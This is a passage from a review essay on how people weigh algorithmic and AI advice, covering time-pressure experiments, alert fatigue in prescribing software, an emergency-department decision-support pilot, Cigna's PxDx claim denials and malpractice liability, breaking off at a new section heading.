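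People in the third profile had less chance of receiving help, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling excluded many people from employment services and deprived them of a right of appeal.

The staff followed the system even though, in an official evaluation described in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The student pilots had similarly followed an aid whose reliability they underestimated. A high rate of agreement with a score can therefore reflect how an office works more than what its staff believe.

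### Why the two agencies differed

One likely reason is that staff could use different information. Allegheny's screeners could weigh the phone call and the original records separately from the score. In Poland, the score came from the clerk's interview. Niklas notes that the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. If the only bus left after a woman's shift would start, and no answer covered this, the clerk might understand the problem but could not include it in the calculation.

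The score also had a different role in each agency. In Allegheny it was one of several considerations, and the county did not expect screeners to follow it every time. In Poland the profile determined what a person could apply for, so a clerk who thought it was wrong could not ignore it and offer a training course.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think having time to inspect the records also helped the screeners. That is plausible, since correct data can't help a screener who never opens the file, but they did not vary the time available. The comparison with Poland doesn't isolate the effect of time either, because the two agencies differed in many other ways.

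The paperwork for an override matters too, but needing a supervisor's approval did not stop screeners in Allegheny from closing a third of flagged cases. The slider experiment is better evidence because a randomly chosen group of suppliers could change a limit without leaving the system. Those suppliers departed further from the advice, though the emails and webinar had also invited them to. An agency that wants staff to use their own knowledge could make overrides as quick to record as acceptances, then check whether the overrides are right.

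Allegheny's screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would catch the same errors.

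## Does a shorter deadline make reviewers defer more?

In most experiments that varied how much time people had, those in a hurry followed the advice somewhat more. The increase was clearest when the advice was on the screen from the start, and following it more wasn't always a mistake. Psychologists and computer scientists ran these experiments, usually giving people a few seconds less to look at an X-ray, a face or a tissue image. Nobody varied how much time Allegheny County's call screeners had to check a score.

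### Two ways a deadline could work

Checking advice takes time, so a deadline could increase deference. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) explains this through anchoring, in which the first information a person sees influences later judgement too much. A reviewer starts from the advice and adjusts away from it as she looks at the evidence. Adjusting takes effort, and if she runs out of time, she stops early. Suppose software tells a pathologist that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. She might lower that estimate to 25% if she has 30 seconds, but only to 33% if she has 10.

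A shorter deadline could also make reviewers defer less, because taking in advice takes time. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis has to notice that the software disagrees, work out why, and decide whether to change her mind. If she has only five seconds left, it is easier to keep what she wrote.

People in a hurry are less accurate on their own and should give good advice more weight, so deferring more under a deadline isn't an error in itself.

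### Drones and suitcases

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable. When it was unreliable, time pressure made their results worse, though the extra dependence may not be the only cause, since people in a hurry also search less well.

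Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might stop people from neglecting good automation. According to a follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under pressure, they complied with it and did at least as well as the aid. But the follow-up found that pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people could then spot them without the aid.

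In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found no sign that time pressure made people depend more on an automated aid. They asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-rays of bags, with either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. For half of the bags, a red or green signal first showed whether the aid had detected a threat. The aid was right for 85% of bags, and nearly all its errors were false alarms.

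People with 5 seconds judged 83.7% of the bags correctly, and people with 10 seconds judged 90.4% correctly. The shorter limit did not significantly change the aid's effect on any measure. Rieger and colleagues suggest that Rice's deadlines were much tighter and may have forced people to depend on the aid. They also point out that their aid was only moderately reliable and the task fairly easy. People were right slightly more often without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so it made sense not to depend on it too much.

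That argument is stronger for people with 10 seconds than for people with 5. Rieger and colleagues also calculated sensitivity, which measures how well someone tells bags with weapons from bags without, regardless of how readily they raise the alarm. The aid scored 2.59, while people averaged 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5. People with 5 seconds were therefore worse than the aid and would probably have done better by following it more.

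That group had only 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in dependence. It also treated a missing answer as "no threat", so someone who ran out of time after a red signal would appear to have rejected the alarm.

In two other luggage-screening experiments, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds per bag. When the advice came before people inspected the bag, the shorter limit worsened performance with or without an aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter limit harmed only people without an aid. Perhaps people who look first can use the advice to correct a rushed judgement, whereas people who see the advice first may search less carefully. But these results concern performance, which can change without any change in deference. Time pressure didn't improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

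### Medicine for aliens

Swaroop and colleagues gave online workers a task that resembled medicine but that anyone could learn. Workers saw a series of sick aliens, each with a list of symptoms and its own rules for which medicines treat them. They scored 1 for choosing the best medicine, 0.5 for the second best and 0 for a wrong one. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.70.

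Some people saw the AI's recommendation first, and others chose a medicine before seeing it. To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen, one showing the time left in the session and one counting down from 60 seconds for each alien. The countdown turned red at zero, but people could carry on. Those who chose a medicine first got another 20 seconds on the countdown when the recommendation appeared.

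Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as the share of answers that matched the AI's when the AI recommended a wrong or second-best medicine. In their first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without timers. Among people who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

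The researchers then noticed that people who began without timers worked faster in later untimed shifts, after they had experienced time pressure, than in their first. The untimed shifts therefore included many people who were still hurrying, so the comparison probably understated the effect of the timers. Doctors may likewise carry the habits of a busy morning into a quiet afternoon, although an experiment with five-minute shifts treating fictional aliens is only weak evidence of that.

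In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and each had timers either throughout or not at all.

| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, advice-first | 41% | 59% |
| Overreliance, judgement-first | 36% | 44% |
| Seconds per alien, advice-first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per alien, judgement-first | 79 | 55 |
| Average score, advice-first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Average score, judgement-first | 0.79 | 0.76 |
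| Average score, no AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |

This time the increase in overreliance among people who saw the advice first was statistically significant (18 percentage points, p = 0.008). The increase was smaller among people who answered first (8 points), which suggests that answering first gives some protection against the effect of a deadline. But the standard errors that Swaroop and colleagues report imply a standard error of about 9 points for this 10-point difference, so chance could easily explain it.

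Some of the extra overreliance may not have been deference either. Even without advice, a person in a hurry might stop at the first medicine that works, and this will sometimes be the second-best medicine that the AI recommended. People in the advice-first group didn't record their own answers beforehand, so nobody can tell how often this happened.

The timers did surprisingly little harm to people who had advice. The average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 for people who saw the advice first, compared with a fall from 0.66 to 0.51 for people without the AI. At the speeds measured, a person who saw the advice first would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. In a crowded emergency department, treating more patients could be worth a small drop in accuracy, unless the extra mistakes include serious ones such as a missed heart attack.

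People also differed consistently in how much they overrelied. Swaroop and colleagues divided people into two equal groups by their overreliance, and could predict from the first half of the session which group a person would be in during the second half. They then looked at people who were randomly shown advice before answering some cases, after answering others, and not at all for the rest. With timers, people in the high-overreliance group scored about 55% on hard cases when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other group did about equally well either way and was faster with the advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of a small part of the sample, but it suggests that a department could ask only the staff who overrely more to answer before seeing the advice.

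Without timers, when advice came first, people who received it only some of the time overrelied on it more than people who always received it. This difference disappeared with timers. Swaroop and colleagues think time pressure had already raised overreliance, so making advice scarcer didn't raise it further.

### Less time before the advice, or after it

When reviewers answer before seeing the advice, a deadline can shorten the time for forming their own judgement, the time for considering the advice, or both. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately as participants solved spatial puzzles and estimated how many things they saw. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to consider it. The effect of having more or less time before the first answer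 depended on the task.

This fits the idea that people need time to take in advice. Participants generally stuck to their first answers, and those with little time to reconsider had more reason to.

In a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people used an AI's prediction to help them predict how students would perform. According to Rosbach and colleagues, participants with less time were less able to move away from the AI's prediction, while those who knew more about the task did so more easily.

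The two results are compatible if people under time pressure tend to stay with whatever they started from. Rastogi's participants started from the AI's prediction, so less time kept them closer to it. Cao's participants answered on their own first and stayed closer to those answers when they had less time to consider the advice. The same deadline could therefore increase deference in one workflow and reduce it in another.

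A deadline can also change which advice people follow. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, the same task Schemmer and colleagues used. The workers answered, saw the AI's advice, which was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer.

Each worker judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. Under the first, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. The second added a penalty of 80 cents for each wrong answer. Under the third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Some workers saw the advice with an explanation, either highlighting on important words or a short text written by ChatGPT.

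Among people who saw the written explanations, the time limit significantly reduced both RAIR and RSR. They switched less often when the advice would have corrected their mistake, and more often when it was wrong. These changes push the overall switch rate in opposite directions, so someone who measured only that rate might have concluded that the deadline had little effect. Both measures also fell among people who saw highlighted words, but not significantly.

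The workers seem to have overestimated how much they needed to rush. They took 30 seconds per review without a time limit and 20 seconds with one, even though the limit was 30 seconds. Haduong and Smith attribute the worse decisions to rushing.

The researchers had expected the threat of losing money to make people more careful, but it didn't clearly help. RSR fell by about 6% among people given no explanation and 8% among those given a written one. Other kinds of pressure may therefore also make people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

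These measures are imprecise because, under each rule, each worker saw only four reviews with correct advice and four with wrong advice. People are right about 55% of the time on this task, so a typical worker had about two mistakes that correct advice could fix and two correct answers that wrong advice could change. When Haduong and Smith modelled all the groups together, pressure was associated with a lower RSR but had no clear effect on RAIR.

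### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues tested 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff on a task from their own work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in an image. More than half of the 28 participants had over 15 years of experience. Each assessed 20 images without help, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

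The average normalised weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.017). An increase of this size may have been about right. When the pathologists worked without the AI, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points with no countdown and 15.3 points with one. If the AI was as accurate as a pathologist with no countdown, and their errors were independent, the best weight to give its advice would rise from 0.50 to 0.56, the same increase that Rosbach and colleagues observed.

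With the AI's help, the average error was smaller, at 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The countdown seemed to increase the error less when the AI was available, though this difference was not significant.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. They treated an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a type of DNA test. Pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. However, the average error in these cases was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

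The evidence on severity is weak. Each average comes from only 19 estimates, and the errors varied widely. The standard error of the 8.4-point difference is about 6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The counts are also too small to rule out a moderate change in frequency.

The two-week gap creates another problem, because a pathologist's estimates vary even without advice. Suppose she ignores the AI and estimates 27% in the first round and 23% in the second. If the true figure is 30% and the AI estimates 20%, her change counts as a case of automation bias. The 38 cases in the two conditions must include some changes like this, but nobody knows how many. A group of pathologists who read the images twice without the AI would have shown how common they are.

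Ordinary variation could also explain some of the increase in the weight of advice. Rosbach and colleagues supported their result with a regression that predicted the final estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's estimate. With the countdown, the coefficient for the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the coefficient for the pathologist's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

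But even pathologists who ignored the AI could produce a positive coefficient for it, because their second estimates and the AI's would both tend to be near the true percentage. If the countdown made their first estimates less accurate, those estimates would predict the second ones less well, and the AI's coefficient could rise without any change in deference.

More experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight. Rosbach and colleagues grouped participants into four bands of experience, and the weight fell by about 0.06 with each higher band. Someone with over 15 years of experience would give the AI about 0.18 less weight than someone with under five, although only two participants were in the lowest band. Giving the AI less weight was not necessarily better, since an experienced pathologist can also reject good advice.

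Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates gave the AI slightly less weight, and those who were more confident in their assisted estimates gave it more. Moving their estimates closer to the AI's may have made them more confident, so the second result doesn't show that confidence caused deference.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used the same design to study what happens when an AI repeats a pathologist's mistake. Pathologists tended to follow the AI more closely when its estimate was similar to their own mistaken one. The countdown increased their reliance on the AI overall but weakened this tendency. The researchers had expected the countdown to strengthen it, because people short of time often fall back on what they already believe. Perhaps the pathologists no longer had time to work out whether the AI agreed with them,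 or didn't remember their own estimates from two weeks earlier.

### Matching faces

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, avoided the long gap between judgements by collecting both within about a minute. In their study, 129 people judged whether pairs of photos showed the same person, as a passport officer must. The photos disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People gave an answer, saw the result from a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer, with no time limit on either response. Hua and colleagues told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

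The accuracy of the first answers in this table follows from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers that were right | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Pairs on which people changed their answer | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |

People changed their answers significantly more often with 2 seconds than with 10. But they made about five more mistakes per 100 pairs in their first answers, so they disagreed more often with the system, which was usually right. With 10 seconds, people disagreed with the system on roughly a third of pairs and switched in a little under half of those disagreements. If they had been just as willing to switch with 2 seconds, the extra disagreements would have added one or two switches per 100 pairs. The actual increase was about three, so a greater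 willingness to defer accounts for at most part of it.

The design also left out one of the main ways that a deadline could increase deference, which is by reducing the time people have to check the advice. The photos had always disappeared by the time the system's verdict appeared, so even people with 10 seconds couldn't look at the faces again. The shorter limit did make people's first judgements worse.

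Hua and colleagues expected people under more time pressure to accept more of the system's errors, but found no significant increase (p = 0.29). The system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an increase. The results did lean in the expected direction. After people saw the system's verdict on pairs it got wrong, their accuracy fell by 44% in the 2-second condition, 45% in the 5-second condition and 31% in the 10-second condition.

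The researchers had already run a larger test of the same idea with different faces. The pattern was similar but not statistically significant, which they attribute to the faces being too easy to match. They may be right, but the earlier result is a reason to be less confident in the later one.

People's confidence predicted whether they would switch to the system's answer better than the system's correctness did. When the system was right, people switched on 30% of the pairs where they had guessed and 7% of the pairs where they had said they were sure. When it was wrong, they switched on 33% and 7%. Confidence was an imperfect basis for these decisions, because people were wrong on about a quarter of the pairs where they said they were sure.

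In every condition, people would have done much better if they had always copied the system, which was right 92.3% of the time. The people with 2 seconds gained the most from its help, partly because they made more mistakes that it could correct, but their main error was still relying on it too little.

### Why the results differ

A shorter deadline probably does make reviewers defer more when they see the advice first. The best evidence is Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment. Rosbach and colleagues' results also support this. Their pathologists had made unaided estimates two weeks earlier, but the AI's figure was on the screen when they looked at the images again. The main exception is the luggage-screening experiment with 5- and 10-second deadlines.

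When reviewers judge a case before seeing the advice, the effect depends on which part of the process the deadline shortens. If they have less time to examine the case, they can switch more often just because they make more mistakes, which probably explains part of the increase in Hua and colleagues' experiment. If they have less time to consider the advice, they may keep their first answer, as Cao and colleagues found. Haduong and Smith's time limit applied to the whole decision, which may be why people switched less when they should have and more when they shouldn't.

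How tight the deadline is probably matters too, because people who can still do most of their usual checks have less need to rely on the advice. Swaroop's timers nearly halved the time people took in the advice-first group, from 76 seconds to 41. In the luggage-screening experiment, the shorter limit cut the average response time by only about a third, from 4.8 seconds to 3.2.

The reliability of the advice doesn't explain the size of the increase in deference very well. The largest increase came in Swaroop's second experiment, where the AI's average score was only slightly higher than that of people working alone without timers. Reliability does affect whether more deference helps a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad.

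Suppose an algorithm is right in 75 of 100 cases, and a reviewer with plenty of time is right in 80. If she always follows the algorithm, she gets five more cases wrong than she would alone. If a deadline reduces her own accuracy to 65, she gets ten more cases right by following it. But if she keeps following it when she has plenty of time again, as people in Swaroop's first experiment seemed to, she will go back to making more errors than she would alone.

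It is harder to establish whether deadlines make people accept more wrong advice, because accurate systems rarely give wrong advice. To show each person 20 errors from a system as accurate as the one in the face-matching experiment, researchers would need about 260 pairs of faces in each condition. They could use a less accurate system, but people might then trust it less. Pathologists and face matchers did not accept significantly more errors under time pressure, but because errors are so rare, this is little reassurance for a hospital or border agency that wants to shorten its reviews.

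Most of these experiments also limit the time for each case, whereas a pathologist usually has a pile of specimens to finish by the end of the day. Hua and colleagues cite research suggesting that one limit for the whole task can harm performance more than a limit on each case. But a limit on the whole task also lets people choose where to save time. A pathologist could accept the software's figure for the images she finds easy and spend the extra time on an image near the 25% threshold. She could not do this with a 10-second countdown on each image.

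## How do workload, fatigue and legal liability change deference at work?

A countdown poorly reproduces the pressure reviewers face at work. A doctor in an emergency department is more likely to have patients waiting, a nurse with a question, hours of the shift behind her and some fear of being sued than a ten-second limit for judging one image. She can also ignore the software altogether, which participants in most experiments can't do.

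In real workplaces, a heavy workload seems to push people towards whatever takes the least effort. They defer less when that means dismissing an alert or leaving a program closed, and more when it means approving what a computer has already decided. Most of the evidence is observational, so other differences between busy and quiet times could explain some of this pattern.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

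Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug may interact with another or the patient is allergic to it. Doctors can change the prescription or override the alert, and they usually override it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021.

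The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which doctors respond less to a type of alert the more often they see it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two academic medical centres where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The rise is small, and doctors may have overridden more alerts because the software produced more irrelevant ones.

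Overriding an alert is underreliance only if the alert was warranted. In the systematic review, the share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68.2% of 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode interaction alerts most often were appropriate. Some of the other 158 overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists made a recommendation for only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and one combination of blood thinners caused about half of the alerts.

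If only 3 alerts in 100 matter and each takes 20 seconds to check, a doctor spends 33 minutes to find three problems, or 11 minutes for each. That may be worthwhile if the problem could kill someone. But a doctor with a full waiting room may understandably stop reading the alerts, and she would be right to dismiss 97 of every 100.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether workload explains why clinicians override software alerts. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, whose software issued drug alerts and reminders about vaccines and tests. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders, while clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

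For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was 5 percentage points higher. But clinicians who saw more patients in a year did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline. These results suggest that clinicians accept fewer reminders because they receive too many at once and too many repeats, rather than because they gradually lose interest.

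The results from Ancker and colleagues don't show that being busy is harmless. The number of visits in a year is a crude measure of pressure, because a part-time clinician can have few visits and still rush through all of them. The study also compared different clinicians, rather than the same clinician at quiet and busy times.

Evidence from single shifts is more limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study collected data at only one point in time and relied partly on nurses' own reports, and the wards with the most alerts may have differed in other ways. The timing of alerts can matter as much as their number. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors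 in Hospitals*, an interview study, a clinician described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and having no interest in a prompt about something else.

### An emergency department where use fell

Alerts interrupt doctors, who can then dismiss them. Doctors have to open other systems themselves, and may not bother when they are busy. A pilot study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of an emergency department for four weeks. Doctors in one unit could use SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, while doctors in the other worked as usual. Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, according to *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026).

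Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who used it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is plausible within a shift, although later hours can also bring more patients and interruptions. Fatigue is a weaker explanation for the decline over four weeks, unless shifts got longer. The novelty of the system may have worn off, or doctors may have found that they seldom learned anything new from it. They also used it selectively, and the odds of use were about three times as high when a radiology consultation was involved.

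Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but this doesn't show that leaving advice unopened made decisions worse. Appropriate advice improves a decision only if the doctor would otherwise have done something worse. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes quicker in the unit with the system, a difference that could be due to chance. In July 2026, Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) had reported the developers' claim that the system shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour.

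The pilot was observational rather than randomised, judging by what appears to be its registry record, reproduced in Syfrah (2025). The reported results also cover only whether doctors opened the system, not whether they followed its advice. A tired doctor might open it less often but accept more of its advice when she does.

### Busy people and tired people

Laboratory research gives a reason to expect more deference under heavy workloads, since Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to handling several tasks at once. This is consistent with the alert studies if the effect of workload depends on what the system does when nobody attends to it. An interaction alert interrupts the doctor, who has to act to clear it. Software that sorts scans into urgent and routine keeps running whether or not anyone checks it, so an overworked radiologist leaves its mistakes uncorrected.

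*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) reports an experiment in which people were more careful with an automated aid, and less prone to complacency and automation bias, when they were short of sleep. They supervised a simulated industrial process, and the aid helped them identify and manage faults. Each person worked one session during the day and another at night, after more than 20 hours awake.

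The tired participants took this care but did worse on a secondary task, and they were at greater risk of performing poorly when they had to go back to working without the aid. Reichenbach and colleagues think the participants compensated for their tiredness by shifting effort to the main task. A doctor at the end of a night shift could do the same only if she had a less important task to neglect. The experiment is also weak evidence about chronic fatigue, because one night in a laboratory is different from months of rotating shifts. But it does show that tired people don't automatically defer to a machine.

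### 1.2 seconds per claim

Health insurance offers an extreme case of fast approval. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the American insurer Cigna uses to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments it accepts for that diagnosis. Insurance rules in many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

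That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken 5,000 hours. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one of them told ProPublica. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test had confirmed the deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of one. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

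Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was created to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. Healthcare Dive reports that Cigna has also said PxDx does not use AI. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

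If ProPublica's account is right, the label makes little difference to the doctors' role, since they were approving a result that a computer had produced. But the case is about how a company organised its reviews. It provides little evidence of how overworked people weigh advice, because a doctor who never sees the file hasn't formed a judgement that the advice could override. Also, no one outside the company knows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

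Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. In March 2025 a judge let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead for at least some of them, while dismissing others (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). A *Joint Stipulation* of 12 August 2026 removed one plaintiff and left two, who want to represent a larger class. Later that month the two sides were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to another *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides have agreed to share witness interviews with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

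### Advice in the trauma room

Emergency teams can't review cases in batches, and they often have to decide before they have all the information. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions in an online experiment with 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American health systems. Each participant watched 12 simulated cases of badly injured children, based on real cases, in which a voice reported the accident, the vital signs and the examination. They had until 30 seconds after the report ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

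Participants handled three cases without AI and three with a display that organised the information as it came in. In the other six, the display also gave recommendations about transfusion and surgery at the end of the report. Each participant received 12 recommendations from the simulated AI, 3 of which were deliberately wrong.

Participants made the right decision about 65% of the time when the display included recommendations and about 56% of the time without AI, a statistically significant difference. Accuracy with the display alone did not differ significantly from either. Neither version of the display slowed participants down.

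The recommendations often came too late to matter. In about half of all decisions, people chose a first answer before hearing the examination findings. In a third of the decisions that were due a recommendation, they had moved on to the next case before it appeared.

The experts who saw a recommendation seldom changed their minds. When a correct recommendation contradicted their initial wrong answer, they switched in 15 cases and kept the wrong answer in 51 (a RAIR of 23%). When a wrong recommendation contradicted their initial correct answer, they kept the correct answer in 29 cases and switched in 2 (an RSR of 94%). They were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, as one might expect of people who decide first and have only seconds to reconsider.

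These counts also make it less clear how the recommendations helped. Fifteen corrections among 408 decisions add less than 4 percentage points to accuracy, although the advice may also have helped people who hadn't answered yet. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between cases where the recommendation was right and cases where it was wrong, which is odd if they improved by following the recommendations. Some of the 9-point gain may be due to chance.

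Afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the AI's recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found disagreeing with the AI useful, even when the AI was wrong, because it made them stop and think. A senior surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting". This surgeon trusted colleagues because they knew how those colleagues had trained, but they knew nothing comparable about the AI. Other participants thought the recommendations lacked nuance.

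A split like this could cause trouble in a real trauma room, where several specialists treat one child. If the surgeon ignores the advice on the screen and the emergency physician accepts it, the team has to settle the disagreement while the child is bleeding. The experiment tested people one at a time, so it can't show how often this would happen. Everyone also had the same deadline, so the results don't show how time pressure affected their deference.

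Some participants worried about the legal consequences of going against the AI. A surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting it in real life because they assumed its training reflected the best standard, though they had "no idea how accurate it is".

### Accountable for what?

Making people answer for their decisions can reduce automation bias. In an experiment Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than those who were not accountable. A reviewer who expects to be asked how she reached a decision has a reason to check the instruments herself. But in Haduong and Smith's experiment, a penalty for wrong answers did not clearly help people use advice better.

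Malpractice law also holds doctors accountable, but it does so after a bad outcome. In a missed-cancer case, for example, jurors already know that the patient had cancer when they look back at the scan the doctor thought was clear. If the AI flagged that scan, its output can become evidence against the doctor.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues used simulated lawsuits to test how an AI's findings affect whether jurors side with a patient against a radiologist. They described the study in *NEJM AI*, and Bettelheim (2026) reported the results for Axios in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had detected what the radiologist missed, mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9%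 of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

This experiment tested jurors and did not measure what doctors do. Real juries also deliberate and hear expert witnesses, and there are few legal precedents so far. But a radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to defer to the AI even when she thinks it is wrong.

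Suppose a radiologist sees what looks like a harmless scar on a lung scan, and the AI flags it as a possible cancer. After taking the flag into account, she puts the chance of cancer at 1.5%. If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, she should order the follow-up only when the chance is above 1 in 51, or about 2%, so she should overrule the AI. Now suppose the prospect of a lawsuit makes a missed cancer twice as bad for her. Her threshold falls to 1 in 101, or about 1%, and she orders the follow-up.

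If she does this for 1,000 such patients, she will find 15 cancers and put 985 healthy people through needless tests. By her own weighting, the 985 tests do more harm than missing the 15 cancers would have (985 against 750). Her final decision matches the AI's advice every time, although the advice never changed her mind about a scan. Bernstein calls the wider problem "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans and examinations that raise costs and worry patients.

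The legal pressure is uneven. Jurors seem to be more lenient toward a radiologist who misses a cancer if the AI missed it too. A radiologist with a slight suspicion could therefore feel safer dismissing it when the AI finds nothing, although ordering a test would still protect her better. Albright suggests that Kentucky's judges may have similarly used algorithmic recommendations to shield themselves from blame.

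Jurors were less likely to rule against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, probably because ignoring a flag looks less careless if many flags are false alarms. Bernstein and his colleagues also found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit, but the doctors under the most pressure from a long queue may have the least time to do it.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and publish performance data for their products. The effect on deference would depend on which clinicians the laws protected. If they protected only doctors who followed the AI, overruling it would become relatively riskier. Protecting all doctors who can show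 that they considered the advice and had a reason for following or rejecting it would remove much of the pressure to defer.

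## Does teaching reviewers about AI help them reject wrong advice?

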